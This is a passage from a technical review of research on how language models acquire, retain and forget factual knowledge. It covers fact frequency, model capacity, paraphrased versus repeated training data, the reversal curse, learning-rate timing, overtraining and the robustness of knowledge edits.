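Researchers don't control how often a fact appears in a real corpus, so they count how often its subject and answer appear together. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for several large pretraining datasets in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For example, for the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

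People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time. The second model had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse overall, but the result still supports a causal link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy.

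Counts of documents that mention both entities are imprecise. When the researchers read a sample of these documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, in *LMEnt*, how often the two entities appeared together predicted a model's accuracy better than a simpler measure, page views for an entity's Wikipedia article.

A threshold of 87 billion tokens corresponds to about 23 evenly spaced exposures in a run of 2 trillion tokens. The accuracy curves rise gradually, with no sharp jump at any such point. This doesn't rule out a threshold for each fact, because facts differ in difficulty and their mentions tend to cluster.

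Larger models do better on rare facts, but the improvement is slow. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM family that a model might need a quadrillion weights to reach competitive accuracy on questions about rare facts, though that is far larger than any model they tested. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe failures on infrequent knowledge as persistent despite the gains from scaling.

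### Competition for capacity

A model might also fail to learn rare facts because it has a limited number of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models can store. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies and counted the learned facts in bits. A birth date in their data had 67,200 possible values, so each one learned counted as about 16 bits.

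With 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of their size and shape. Cutting the exposures to 100 halved this to about 1 bit per weight, as long as the training data contained only biographies.

Adding junk data made a much bigger difference. When seven eighths of the tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures per fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 at 1,000 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special marker at the start of every useful text, much like the name of a trustworthy website. With the marker, capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of only 2.

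The marker did not bring the exposures closer together, so whether a model keeps a fact must depend on what happens between exposures as well as the number of steps between them. The marker may have helped the model keep useful facts separate from the junk.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharp frequency threshold, which they attribute to model capacity alone. They mixed invented biographies with web text in different proportions. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the data, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. More training did not help below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing even after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

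In that run, each biography appeared about once every 170 million tokens. Chang and colleagues estimate that OLMo's smaller model takes more than 10 billion tokens to completely lose what it learned from an exposure. The two models differ too much for a precise comparison, but gaps between exposures seem a poor explanation for this failure. The model also had enough capacity for all the biographies. By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, one such person's details contain about 48 bits of information, so all 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the model could store 140 million.

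Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocation. Training reduces the average loss over all the data, so each bit of capacity tends to go where it reduces that loss the most. If a fact is too rare, using the same capacity to predict web text better brings a larger reduction. A bigger model has already captured the most valuable patterns in web text and has capacity left for rarer facts. Their theory predicts that the minimum frequency falls with model size as a power law:

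minimum frequency ∝ 1 / (model size)^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one was 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The researchers saw a similar trend in three families of existing models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

A model can therefore learn more from less data. In the 410-million-weight model, keeping just over half of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to about 40%, because each remaining biography appeared more often. Keeping 62.5% of them left accuracy near zero. The decay account also predicts a benefit from more frequent exposure, so this result does not favor one explanation over the other.

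### Why frequent facts are forgotten too

A model can forget a fact during pretraining even while seeing it often, so facts do not fade only between exposures. *LMEnt* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia and tested it every 20,000 steps. For each interval between tests, they counted the chunks of text that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact. The model learned 8% of the rarest facts, which appeared in 1 to 10 chunks, but it also forgot 5.2% of the most frequent ones, which appeared in more than 1,000.

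A fact that appears more than 1,000 times in 20,000 steps comes up more than once every 20 steps on average. Based on Chang and colleagues' curve, very little of the gain should fade in that time, so long gaps between appearances are unlikely to explain why the model forgot these facts.

A model knows more of the frequent facts to begin with, so it has more of them to forget, which may explain some of the pattern. The test also records only whether an answer is right or wrong, and a small change in probability can switch the result.

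How a text refers to its subject may also affect whether a model learns a fact. Frequent facts often appear in passages that say "he" or "the team" in place of a name, and a co-occurrence count treats these like any other mention. Among the most frequent facts, the share of passages naming both the subject and the answer was larger for facts the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing the wording would help.

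Continued pretraining shows a similar pattern. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), knowledge about frequently mentioned entities improved in the first few passes through new documents, then declined without stabilizing. Models learned almost nothing about rare entities. This was true even for OLMo, where the new documents came from the same kind of data as its original pretraining, so an unfamiliar text style cannot explain the difference.

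*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared models' individual answers before and after continued pretraining. Models that corrected more of their wrong answers also lost more of their right ones, and both numbers rose with the learning rate. Even when average accuracy on older facts stayed flat or improved, the models that changed most lost 9–16% of the true-or-false answers they had got right before.

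Frequent facts may be forgotten in the same way. Each mention of an entity changes weights that also support other facts about it, so when an entity appears constantly, the model has many chances both to learn facts about it and to disturb those it has already learned. *LMEnt* does not test this explanation directly. High frequency makes a fact harder to override with a false statement in the prompt, but that is a different kind of durability from surviving further training.

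## Repeated statements and varied wording

Counting how often a fact appears in the training data treats a thousand copies of one sentence the same as a thousand different sentences, but varied wording greatly helps a model use the fact. However, the most direct experiment so far suggests that varied wording does little to help a fact survive later training.

### Why a model can recite a fact without being able to use it

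Training makes each token more likely given everything that came before it, but the loss doesn't specify which part of the earlier text the model should rely on. If a person's biography always appears in the same words, the model can learn to predict the employer from the birth date, university and major that come before it. It can then recite the biography perfectly, but a question that gives only the person's name provides none of those cues. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only cue that always comes before the employer.

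Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in 2023, in an earlier paper from the same series as their capacity measurements. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, and generated six-sentence biographies from templates. They pretrained small models from scratch on everyone's biographies and fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They then asked the models the same questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

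| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the second group |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row went through the biographies 540 times and could predict the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy, so its failure was not due to too little training. A model more than five times larger also failed after 1,350 passes. More than half of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which the model got right for 33% of people. The birth date always came directly after the name in the biographies.

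To find out when each detail became available to the model, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict it from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was already near 100% when the model had processed only the person's name.

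Mixing questions into pretraining can also make facts usable, even without varied wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with the questions about the first group, accuracy on the second group reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. Adding varied biographies for only some people also improved answers about the others, so a model seems to learn a general way of storing facts about people.

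Repetition itself may not be the problem either. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorized facts by rote through a special key token, then learned to treat that token like a meaningful prompt. The more thoroughly they memorized the facts, the better they generalized. One possible reason for the contrast with the biographies is that this form links the subject to the answer with no other details in between for the model to rely on.

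### The reversal curse

Rewording a fact does not help a model answer a question that reverses the fact's order if every version keeps that order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in 30 of the facts and the description came first in another 30. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

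When a question followed the training order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. The second figure is lower partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. When the question reversed the order, accuracy was about zero for both, and the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers also trained the model on other facts stated in both orders so that it could learn the pattern, but this made no difference.

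Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores the fact. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A so that it leads to B. The loss measures only how well the model predicts B from A, so the update need not help it predict A from B.

Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on normal text and on a reversed copy that kept names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

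Facts learned in pretraining can have the same weakness. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Web text probably states many well-known facts in both directions, whereas a fine-tuned fact appears only in the wordings its trainers chose.

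### Which formats work in fine-tuning

Varied wording also helps with real documents. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, continued training Llama 2 on 117 news articles about events that happened after its original training data ended. Training on the articles alone improved its answers about the events only modestly. Adding machine-written rewrites helped much more, especially when the instructions for rewriting produced more variety. Rewrites by Llama 2 itself were also effective, so the gain did not depend on a stronger model that might already have known about the events. However, adding rewrites also increased the amount of training text, so variety was not the only thing that changed.

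In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) controlled for this by giving each fact about 10,000 characters of training text, regardless of format. They used LoRA to fine-tune nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models and tested each on six kinds of task. They kept only test questions that the original model answered correctly five times out of five when its prompt contained the necessary information.

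Question-and-answer pairs were the best training format for almost every task, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst. Question-and-answer training even beat article training when the model had to fill in a blank in an article. The exception was reasoning, where worked examples of reasoning with the fact helped most, though accuracy was fairly low with every format.

Models also learned numbers less reliably than categorical facts, such as which fossils occur together, and the difference was largest after training on articles. Their wrong numbers were usually of the right order of magnitude, for example 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell steadily as Zhao and colleagues increased the number of facts from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training data in proportion.

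These tests were run right after fine-tuning, so they measure learning and usability but not retention. They are still a reason to be careful when comparing retention experiments, because a model trained on articles may have learned its new facts less well to begin with than one trained on questions and answers.

### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues tested usability and retention together by teaching Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time. Most contradicted common knowledge. Before training, the main 4-billion-weight model answered 4% of the test questions correctly under lenient grading, compared with 91% when the fact was in its prompt. For each fact, the researchers trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

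The experiment compared two kinds of training data. The repeated version contained the same statement many times in two fixed formats. The varied version contained 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with the ordinary rule.

After a model learned a single fact from repeated statements, it scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. It could often state the fact but not apply it. After varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long didn't consistently improve scores on the harder questions. After this longer training, the gap was 27.4 points for repeated statements, but only 5.4 points for varied examples that only asked for the fact or restated it. The benefit of varied examples therefore doesn't depend on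 showing the model what follows from the fact.

The gap was much larger after training on all twenty facts. Under strict grading, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Other training methods did no better than varied examples. In distillation, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing the fact. Accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the student trained on the teacher's answers, and 27% or 31%, depending on the version, when it trained on its own.

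O'Neill and colleagues also tried to keep the LoRA additions from interfering with each other by making each respond to different directions in the model's activations. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, which is no clear improvement. The overlap between the directions was already under 1% of the maximum, so the constraint had little to remove.

### Whose wording protects a fact

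The comparison between 1% and 46% changes both how the model learned the earlier facts and how it learned the later ones. To separate the two, O'Neill and colleagues taught models one original fact and then ten later facts, with repeated or varied data for each part. They did this for 24 original facts, always with the same later facts in the same order. The table gives the models' strict accuracy on the original fact at the end:

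| | Later facts taught with repeated statements | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact taught with repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Original fact taught with varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact changed accuracy by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1).

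This result counts against Wen and Zhang's suggestion that pretraining facts may outlast edits because paraphrasing protects them. Varied examples make a fact easier to use at first, but here they gave it no visible advantage after ten more facts were added. A developer who paraphrases one correction and then adds others by repeating single sentences will probably lose the first one.

It is less certain that wording made the later training harmful, because training on repeated statements also changed the weights more, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. An experiment that matched the size of the weight changes could settle this.

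The result is compatible with what Chang and colleagues saw during pretraining. Paraphrased facts usually decayed more slowly, but identical text had produced larger gains to begin with, so the two kinds of fact ended up at a similar level, as they did for O'Neill and colleagues.

The slower decay also depended on large batches, whereas O'Neill and colleagues trained on one example at a time. Chang and colleagues always used ordinary pretraining text for the later training, so they never varied the factor that mattered most in the crossed experiment. The two results are compatible if paraphrasing a fact protects it slightly in large-batch training and hardly at all in small-batch fine-tuning. The confidence interval for the effect of the original fact's wording also includes a small benefit.

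### What is left of a forgotten fact

Facts that the model had learned from repeated statements kept a median of 69% of their gain in log-probability even when the model failed every question about them. Of 327 wrong answers to these questions, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have lost access to the older fact without losing the fact itself.

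The evidence for that reading is indirect. It rests on the log-probability of only one statement per fact, and these models were trained on each fact as a fixed statement. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies show that a model can memorize a text without being able to answer questions about it. The surviving 69% may therefore reflect a memorized sentence rather than a usable association that something is blocking.

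General damage to the model is another possible cause of forgetting. After the model was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its average accuracy on a set of 100 unrelated tasks, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy at applying a new fact given in the prompt fell less, from 83.3% to 73.9%. When the researchers put the twenty trained facts in the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of the harder questions about them correctly, far more than it could answer from its weights alone.

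General damage therefore cannot explain all the forgetting after varied training. It might explain more of the fall to 1% after repeated statements, because that training changed the weights more and so could have done more harm.

### Repetition in reasoning training

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) reports that repetition can also make a skill fragile. Sheikh started with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that already solved about 95% of a set of competition mathematics problems. He trained copies of the model on its own correct solutions to other problems, using the same number of updates for each copy, and then fine-tuned them on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics.

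| Solutions used in the first stage | Accuracy after the first stage | After one pass of instruction tuning | After a short stage at three times the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| The same 579 problems, with a new solution each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

The three models were almost equal after the first stage, so a test at that point would not have revealed the weakness. The last row shows that the damage came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. About three passes through the 579 solutions did not harm this model. In the harsher stage, models trained on repeated problems always lost more than the model that saw each solution once, but the difference ranged from 13 to 61 points depending on which problems were repeated.

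Sheikh also has stronger evidence than O'Neill and colleagues that the lost ability was still in the model. After the harsher stage, five updates on 160 new mathematics examples closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on reasoning about mostly non-mathematical questions worked equally well, so the model did not need to relearn the mathematics. In a gentler version of the later stage, mixing in a small share of the original solutions (known as replay) almost entirely prevented the loss.

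All three models went through the same later training, so repetition in the earlier material caused the damage. O'Neill and colleagues found the reverse for facts. The most likely explanation is that Sheikh's model already had the skill, while the invented facts were new. When Sheikh taught the model a new skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a length limit, repetition mainly made it learn less. The model solved 37.9% of test problems after training on repeated solutions, compared with 66.3% after seeing each solution once. In a gentle later stage, the model trained on repeated solutions lost no more percentage points than the other, although it lost a somewhat larger share of what it had learned. The harsher stage erased the new skill in both models.

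## How the timing of training affects what is kept

A fact introduced early in training is followed by more training than one introduced late. The learning rate is also different, the model is less developed, and its weights store fewer other facts. Any of these differences could affect how long a fact lasts. Experiments that move a fact to another point in training usually change several of them at once.

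### How much training comes afterwards

More training after an example usually means more forgetting. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, showed this for image, speech and language models. Their interest was privacy, so they tested whether an attacker could still tell that a model had trained on a particular example. In the speech and language models they inserted random strings, called canaries. They then ranked every string they might have chosen by the model's loss on it:

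exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true canary)

Exposure is highest when the true canary has the lowest loss of all the candidate strings. Each point of exposure lost doubles the number of strings an attacker has to try. In the speech model, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after the canaries left the training data, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was roughly 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen. In a language model with 110 million weights, exposure dropped to the level of random guessing within 10,000 steps. Repeating a canary more often slowed forgetting but did not prevent it.

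Random strings are an extreme case because nothing else in the corpus supports them. Wei and colleagues used more ordinary text in their Hubble models. Six of these models had 1 billion weights and were each trained on 100 billion tokens, with the text inserted during only one half or one quarter of the run. The model that saw the text in the first quarter forgot it, while the model that saw it in the last quarter memorized more than one that saw the same copies spread over the whole run. The researchers tested the models as soon as pretraining ended, so the advantage of late text might not survive further training.

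The training that turns a finished model into an assistant seems to do less damage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* put an OLMo 2 model through the full official recipe of instruction, preference and reinforcement training. Afterwards, the average effect of a single exposure to a document was still about nine tenths as large. The effects of individual documents were less stable. The correlation between a document's effect before and after this training was only 0.32, though measurement noise probably explains part of the low correlation.

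### The learning rate during and after exposure

The number of later training steps is a poor measure of how much they disturb a learned fact, because a step at a high learning rate changes the weights more. Jagielski and colleagues cut the learning rate of an image classifier to one tenth partway through training. The model forgot examples seen just before the cut more slowly than those seen just after it, because it had learned the earlier ones through large updates and only small updates followed.

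*Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes the same effect in a language model that retrieves web pages from memory. In one round of training, 5,900 steps followed the items from early in the final stretch, but at low learning rates, and the model retained those items as well as ones it saw later. The paper therefore measures forgetting against the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. In another round, where the learning rate declined gradually across 74% of the training, the model retained items from before and during the decline equally well.

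This sum also helps explain the Hubble results. The learning rate in those runs fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve. Text seen at the end of the first quarter of training was followed by three times as many steps as text seen at the start of the last quarter, but the learning rates of those steps add up to about nine times as much. A different schedule could have produced a smaller gap.

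Late exposure has a drawback, because the learning rate may by then be too low for the model to learn much from an example. According to *Octen-WebGR*, a model retains an item best if it sees the item late, but while the rate is still high enough to learn it. The best rate for learning facts may also differ from the best rate for other abilities. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* tried nine learning rates on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. The model's score on questions about current events peaked at a rate near 0.00003 and collapsed at higher rates, while its general abilities were still improving at ten times that rate.

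Low learning rates may also encourage a model to memorize wording. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), when the learning rate started to fall earlier, it took fewer repetitions of text to harm performance on new text. The paper suggests that a model fits repeated samples more closely at low rates.

Fine-tuning comes last, so facts learned that way have the advantage of being recent. They lose it as soon as further training begins at a substantial learning rate.

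### Facts that arrive before the model can store them

At the very start of training, a model may be unable to keep facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. Their main model had 44 million weights and learned six details about each of 64,000 people. They never repeated a biography exactly and tested each person's details in wordings the model had not seen for that person.

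Learning went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, such as how many people attended each university.
2. Performance then stopped improving. The model did as well as possible for one that knows these overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. The model began to link particular people to their details, and accuracy rose.

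During the plateau, the model was developing the attention patterns it needed for recall. Attention moves information between token positions. To predict a person's university, the model has to move information from the name to the position where the answer belongs. Until it can do that, the training signal from a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving the attention patterns of one model at different points in training and forcing a new model to use them from the start. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They conclude that the final model retains nothing from the data it saw before the plateau ended.

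In this setting, the earliest facts are the least likely to survive unless they appear again. The experiment used one narrow kind of text, and the researchers only speculate that similar plateaus occur in ordinary pretraining. Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint, after 170 billion tokens, could already learn facts, so any such plateau must have ended by then.

### Why new people damage memories of old ones

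Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned their finished model on people it had never seen. Within a few hundred steps, performance on the original people collapsed, while the model had learned very little about the new ones. The drop was larger when there were more new people. With longer training, the model started to learn about the new people.

Fine-tuning was difficult partly because the model already gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. It had begun to do this at about the time it learned its first facts about individuals. Fine-tuning had to correct these answers before the model could learn the right ones, and the updates also changed weights that the older facts relied on.

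Further training on people the model had already seen did not have this effect. In another run, the model knew 8,000 frequently mentioned people well but correctly answered only about half of the questions about 120,000 others. Fine-tuning on these others raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse. The damage therefore came from adding new people rather than simply from further training.

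Fine-tuning probably did the damage either by disrupting the attention patterns that retrieve facts or by changing the feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) that store them. The attention patterns changed very little. The researchers also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network without attention, which had learned 8,192 random pairs before they added new ones. These results suggest that fine-tuning damaged the stored associations themselves, although some correct answers survived even when the average loss was close to that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

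### Whether long pretraining makes a model fragile

More pretraining does not always make a model's knowledge more resistant to fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it scored up to 3% worse on instruction following and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a model with 7 billion weights at up to 3 trillion tokens.

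The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run, so each one also had a different learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. These models also lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. Lowering the fine-tuning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model learned the new task less well.

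They also analyze a simple linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Let σₙ be the strength of the nth pattern, d the number of dimensions and γ the size of the noise. When the network learns one more pattern, its loss after the noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) · σₙ

Each new pattern the network learns improves its predictions but also gives the noise more to disturb. For strong patterns, the improvement outweighs the added disturbance. Late in training, only weak patterns are left, and once a pattern's strength σₙ falls below 2dγ², learning it makes the disturbed network worse.

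The learning rate schedule also matters, so two models pretrained on the same amount of data can differ in how much they retain after fine-tuning. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), models with 60 million weights had a better trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old material when pretraining used a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decline in the rate. The best trade-off came from a decline lasting 5% of training, the shortest tested, while 20% was best for the pretrained model's performance before fine-tuning.

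### Knowledge entropy

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for an internal cause. A feed-forward layer can be described as a store of memory vectors. For each token, the layer computes a coefficient for every vector and adds the vectors together in those proportions. Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over many tokens and rescaled the averages within a layer into shares pᵢ that sum to one. **Knowledge entropy** is then

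H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, added up over all layers

Entropy is high when the model uses many memory vectors about equally and low when it relies mostly on a few. Because vectors with larger coefficients receive larger updates, low entropy concentrates new learning on the vectors the model already uses most.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo models. To see whether this affected learning, the researchers took checkpoints from different stages and trained them on about 210 million tokens of medical abstracts, mixed with Chang and colleagues' invented passages. The table gives the percentage improvement in log-probability on test sentences about the passages, and the percentage loss on six tests of science and common sense, for the model with 1 billion weights:

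| Learning rate in later training | Measure | From step 118,000 | From step 369,000 | From step 554,000 | From step 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | New facts: improvement | 25.2% | 24.8% | 21.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.0004 | Earlier abilities: loss | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 19.5% |
| 0.0001 | New facts: improvement | 21.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.0001 | Earlier abilities: loss | 2.4% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 7.3% |

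At the higher learning rate, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. At the lower rate, the decline in learning almost disappeared, but the loss of earlier abilities still tripled from the first checkpoint to the last. The increase in forgetting is therefore the more robust result, and it agrees with what Springer and colleagues found.

The evidence that knowledge entropy causes these changes is weaker. Entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning across checkpoints, but anything that changes steadily during pretraining would also correlate with learning. The fall in entropy was also small, around half a percent or less in the smaller model. Kim and colleagues tested causation directly by boosting the less active half of the memory vectors in the last checkpoint. The model then learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than a mid-pretraining checkpoint with similar entropy.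 The same change made earlier checkpoints worse.

Chang and colleagues found that later checkpoints learn facts no less readily, which seems to contradict this, but the two experiments mostly cover different stages of training. Chang and colleagues' last checkpoint came after 1.5 trillion tokens, or about step 369,000 in the table. Up to that point, Kim and colleagues saw hardly any decline in learning either. Chang and colleagues also continued with ordinary pretraining text, while Kim and colleagues used medical abstracts. When Kim and colleagues replaced the abstracts with general web text, the gap between early and late checkpoints shrank from 6.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

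Springer et al. and Kim et al. measured forgetting by testing models on general benchmarks or on how well they predict web text, so neither study shows how long a particular fact lasts. Their results are still evidence against the idea that longer pretraining makes everything in a model more resistant to forgetting.

### Training order in a model's activations

A model's internal activity can also reveal when it was last trained on something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, divided into six groups, with one group following another in training. They replaced every name with an invented one so that the model could not link the names to anything it had learned in pretraining.

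They then asked the model about these people and averaged its activations for each group. On a suitable two-dimensional plot, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A simple classifier could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people left out of the classifier's training data.

When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so its position did not depend on when the model was first trained on it. More training on a group also moved it in that direction. Recency cannot be the whole explanation, because after 30 passes over all six groups mixed together, the classifier still reached about 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of its activations did not explain the effect either.

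After extra training on the task, the model itself could correctly identify which of two training stages an invented name came from 79.8% of the time. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might use such information to recognize and resist implanted facts. They did not show that models do this or that older facts are harder to change. They also did not test whether the order of facts within pretraining can be detected in the same way.

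### Early exposure with and without repetition

Two experiments by Zucchet and colleagues show that whether a model keeps what it learns early depends heavily on later training. In one, they divided 64,000 people into groups and trained a model on facts about each group in turn, without returning to earlier groups. The model forgot earlier groups much faster than it learned new ones. But with eight groups, the learning rate was so low by the end that the model performed better on the seventh group than on the eighth.

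In the other experiment, training began with a subset of 128,000 people and then continued with everyone, including the subset. The model reached 94.9% accuracy on the whole population, higher than when it trained on everyone from the start. Starting with fewer people probably helped it develop the attention patterns for recall sooner. The model retained the subset's facts because they kept appearing in training.

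Learning a fact early therefore does not in itself protect it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi similarly concluded that continued exposure was the main protection for the medical codes their model knew before fine-tuning. Common pretraining facts also keep appearing until close to the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is low.

Feng and colleagues' experiment with music texts is the main evidence that earlier exposure makes material more robust to later fine-tuning. However, the web pages mixed in with the early texts could have helped as much as the timing.

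Continued exposure during fine-tuning also has limits. When Zucchet and colleagues replayed biographies of the original people while teaching the model about new ones, performance on the original people still fell at first, but the replay helped the model recover the lost facts as training went on.

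## Why facts seen often are hard to overwrite

Frequent repetition helps a model learn a fact, and continued repetition helps it remember the fact. Repetition should also make the fact harder to replace, because the model has had more chances to learn the old answer, usually in more wordings. Experiments with editing, prompting and unlearning mostly support this. However, one recent experiment found that when models learn something else, they lose facts with popular answers more often than other facts.

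### Editing facts about popular subjects

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested the effect of popularity on CounterFact edits. They used ROME and MEMIT to replace one true answer at a time with a false one, then checked whether the model produced the false answer. On Llama-2-7B-chat, both methods succeeded 99.9% of the time on the prompt used for the edit. On reworded prompts, success fell to 74.7% for ROME and 78.2% for MEMIT.

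The researchers then grouped the facts by three measures of popularity. Two of them use Wikidata, a database that stores facts as links between entities. Success on the original prompt declined only slightly as popularity rose, but success on rephrased prompts dropped well below its average for the most popular facts:

| Measure of popularity | Drop for ROME | Drop for MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page | about 14 points | about 11 points |
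| Number of links the subject has in Wikidata | about 21 points | about 13 points |
| Number of two-step paths between subject and answer in Wikidata | about 9 points | about 7 points |

An edit to a popular fact can therefore look complete when tested only with the edit's own prompt, even though the model still fails to give the new answer when the prompt is reworded.

Some of this difference may come from facts the model never learned. Before editing, Llama-2-7B-chat completed only 31.8% of the CounterFact prompts with the true answer, or 57.0% when the prompt included worked examples. For roughly 15% of the facts, the model gave the true answer no higher probability than the false one. An edit to such a fact has little to overwrite, and unlearned facts are probably more common among obscure subjects. But the correlation between a fact's popularity and whether the model had learned it was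 weak, mostly 0.1 to 0.3, so unlearned facts are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Editing benchmarks also tend to use obscure facts. Many subjects in CounterFact and zsRE had between 100 and 1,000 page views a month, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 in two standard question-answering datasets. High scores on the editing benchmarks probably overstate how well editing would work on the facts people usually ask about.

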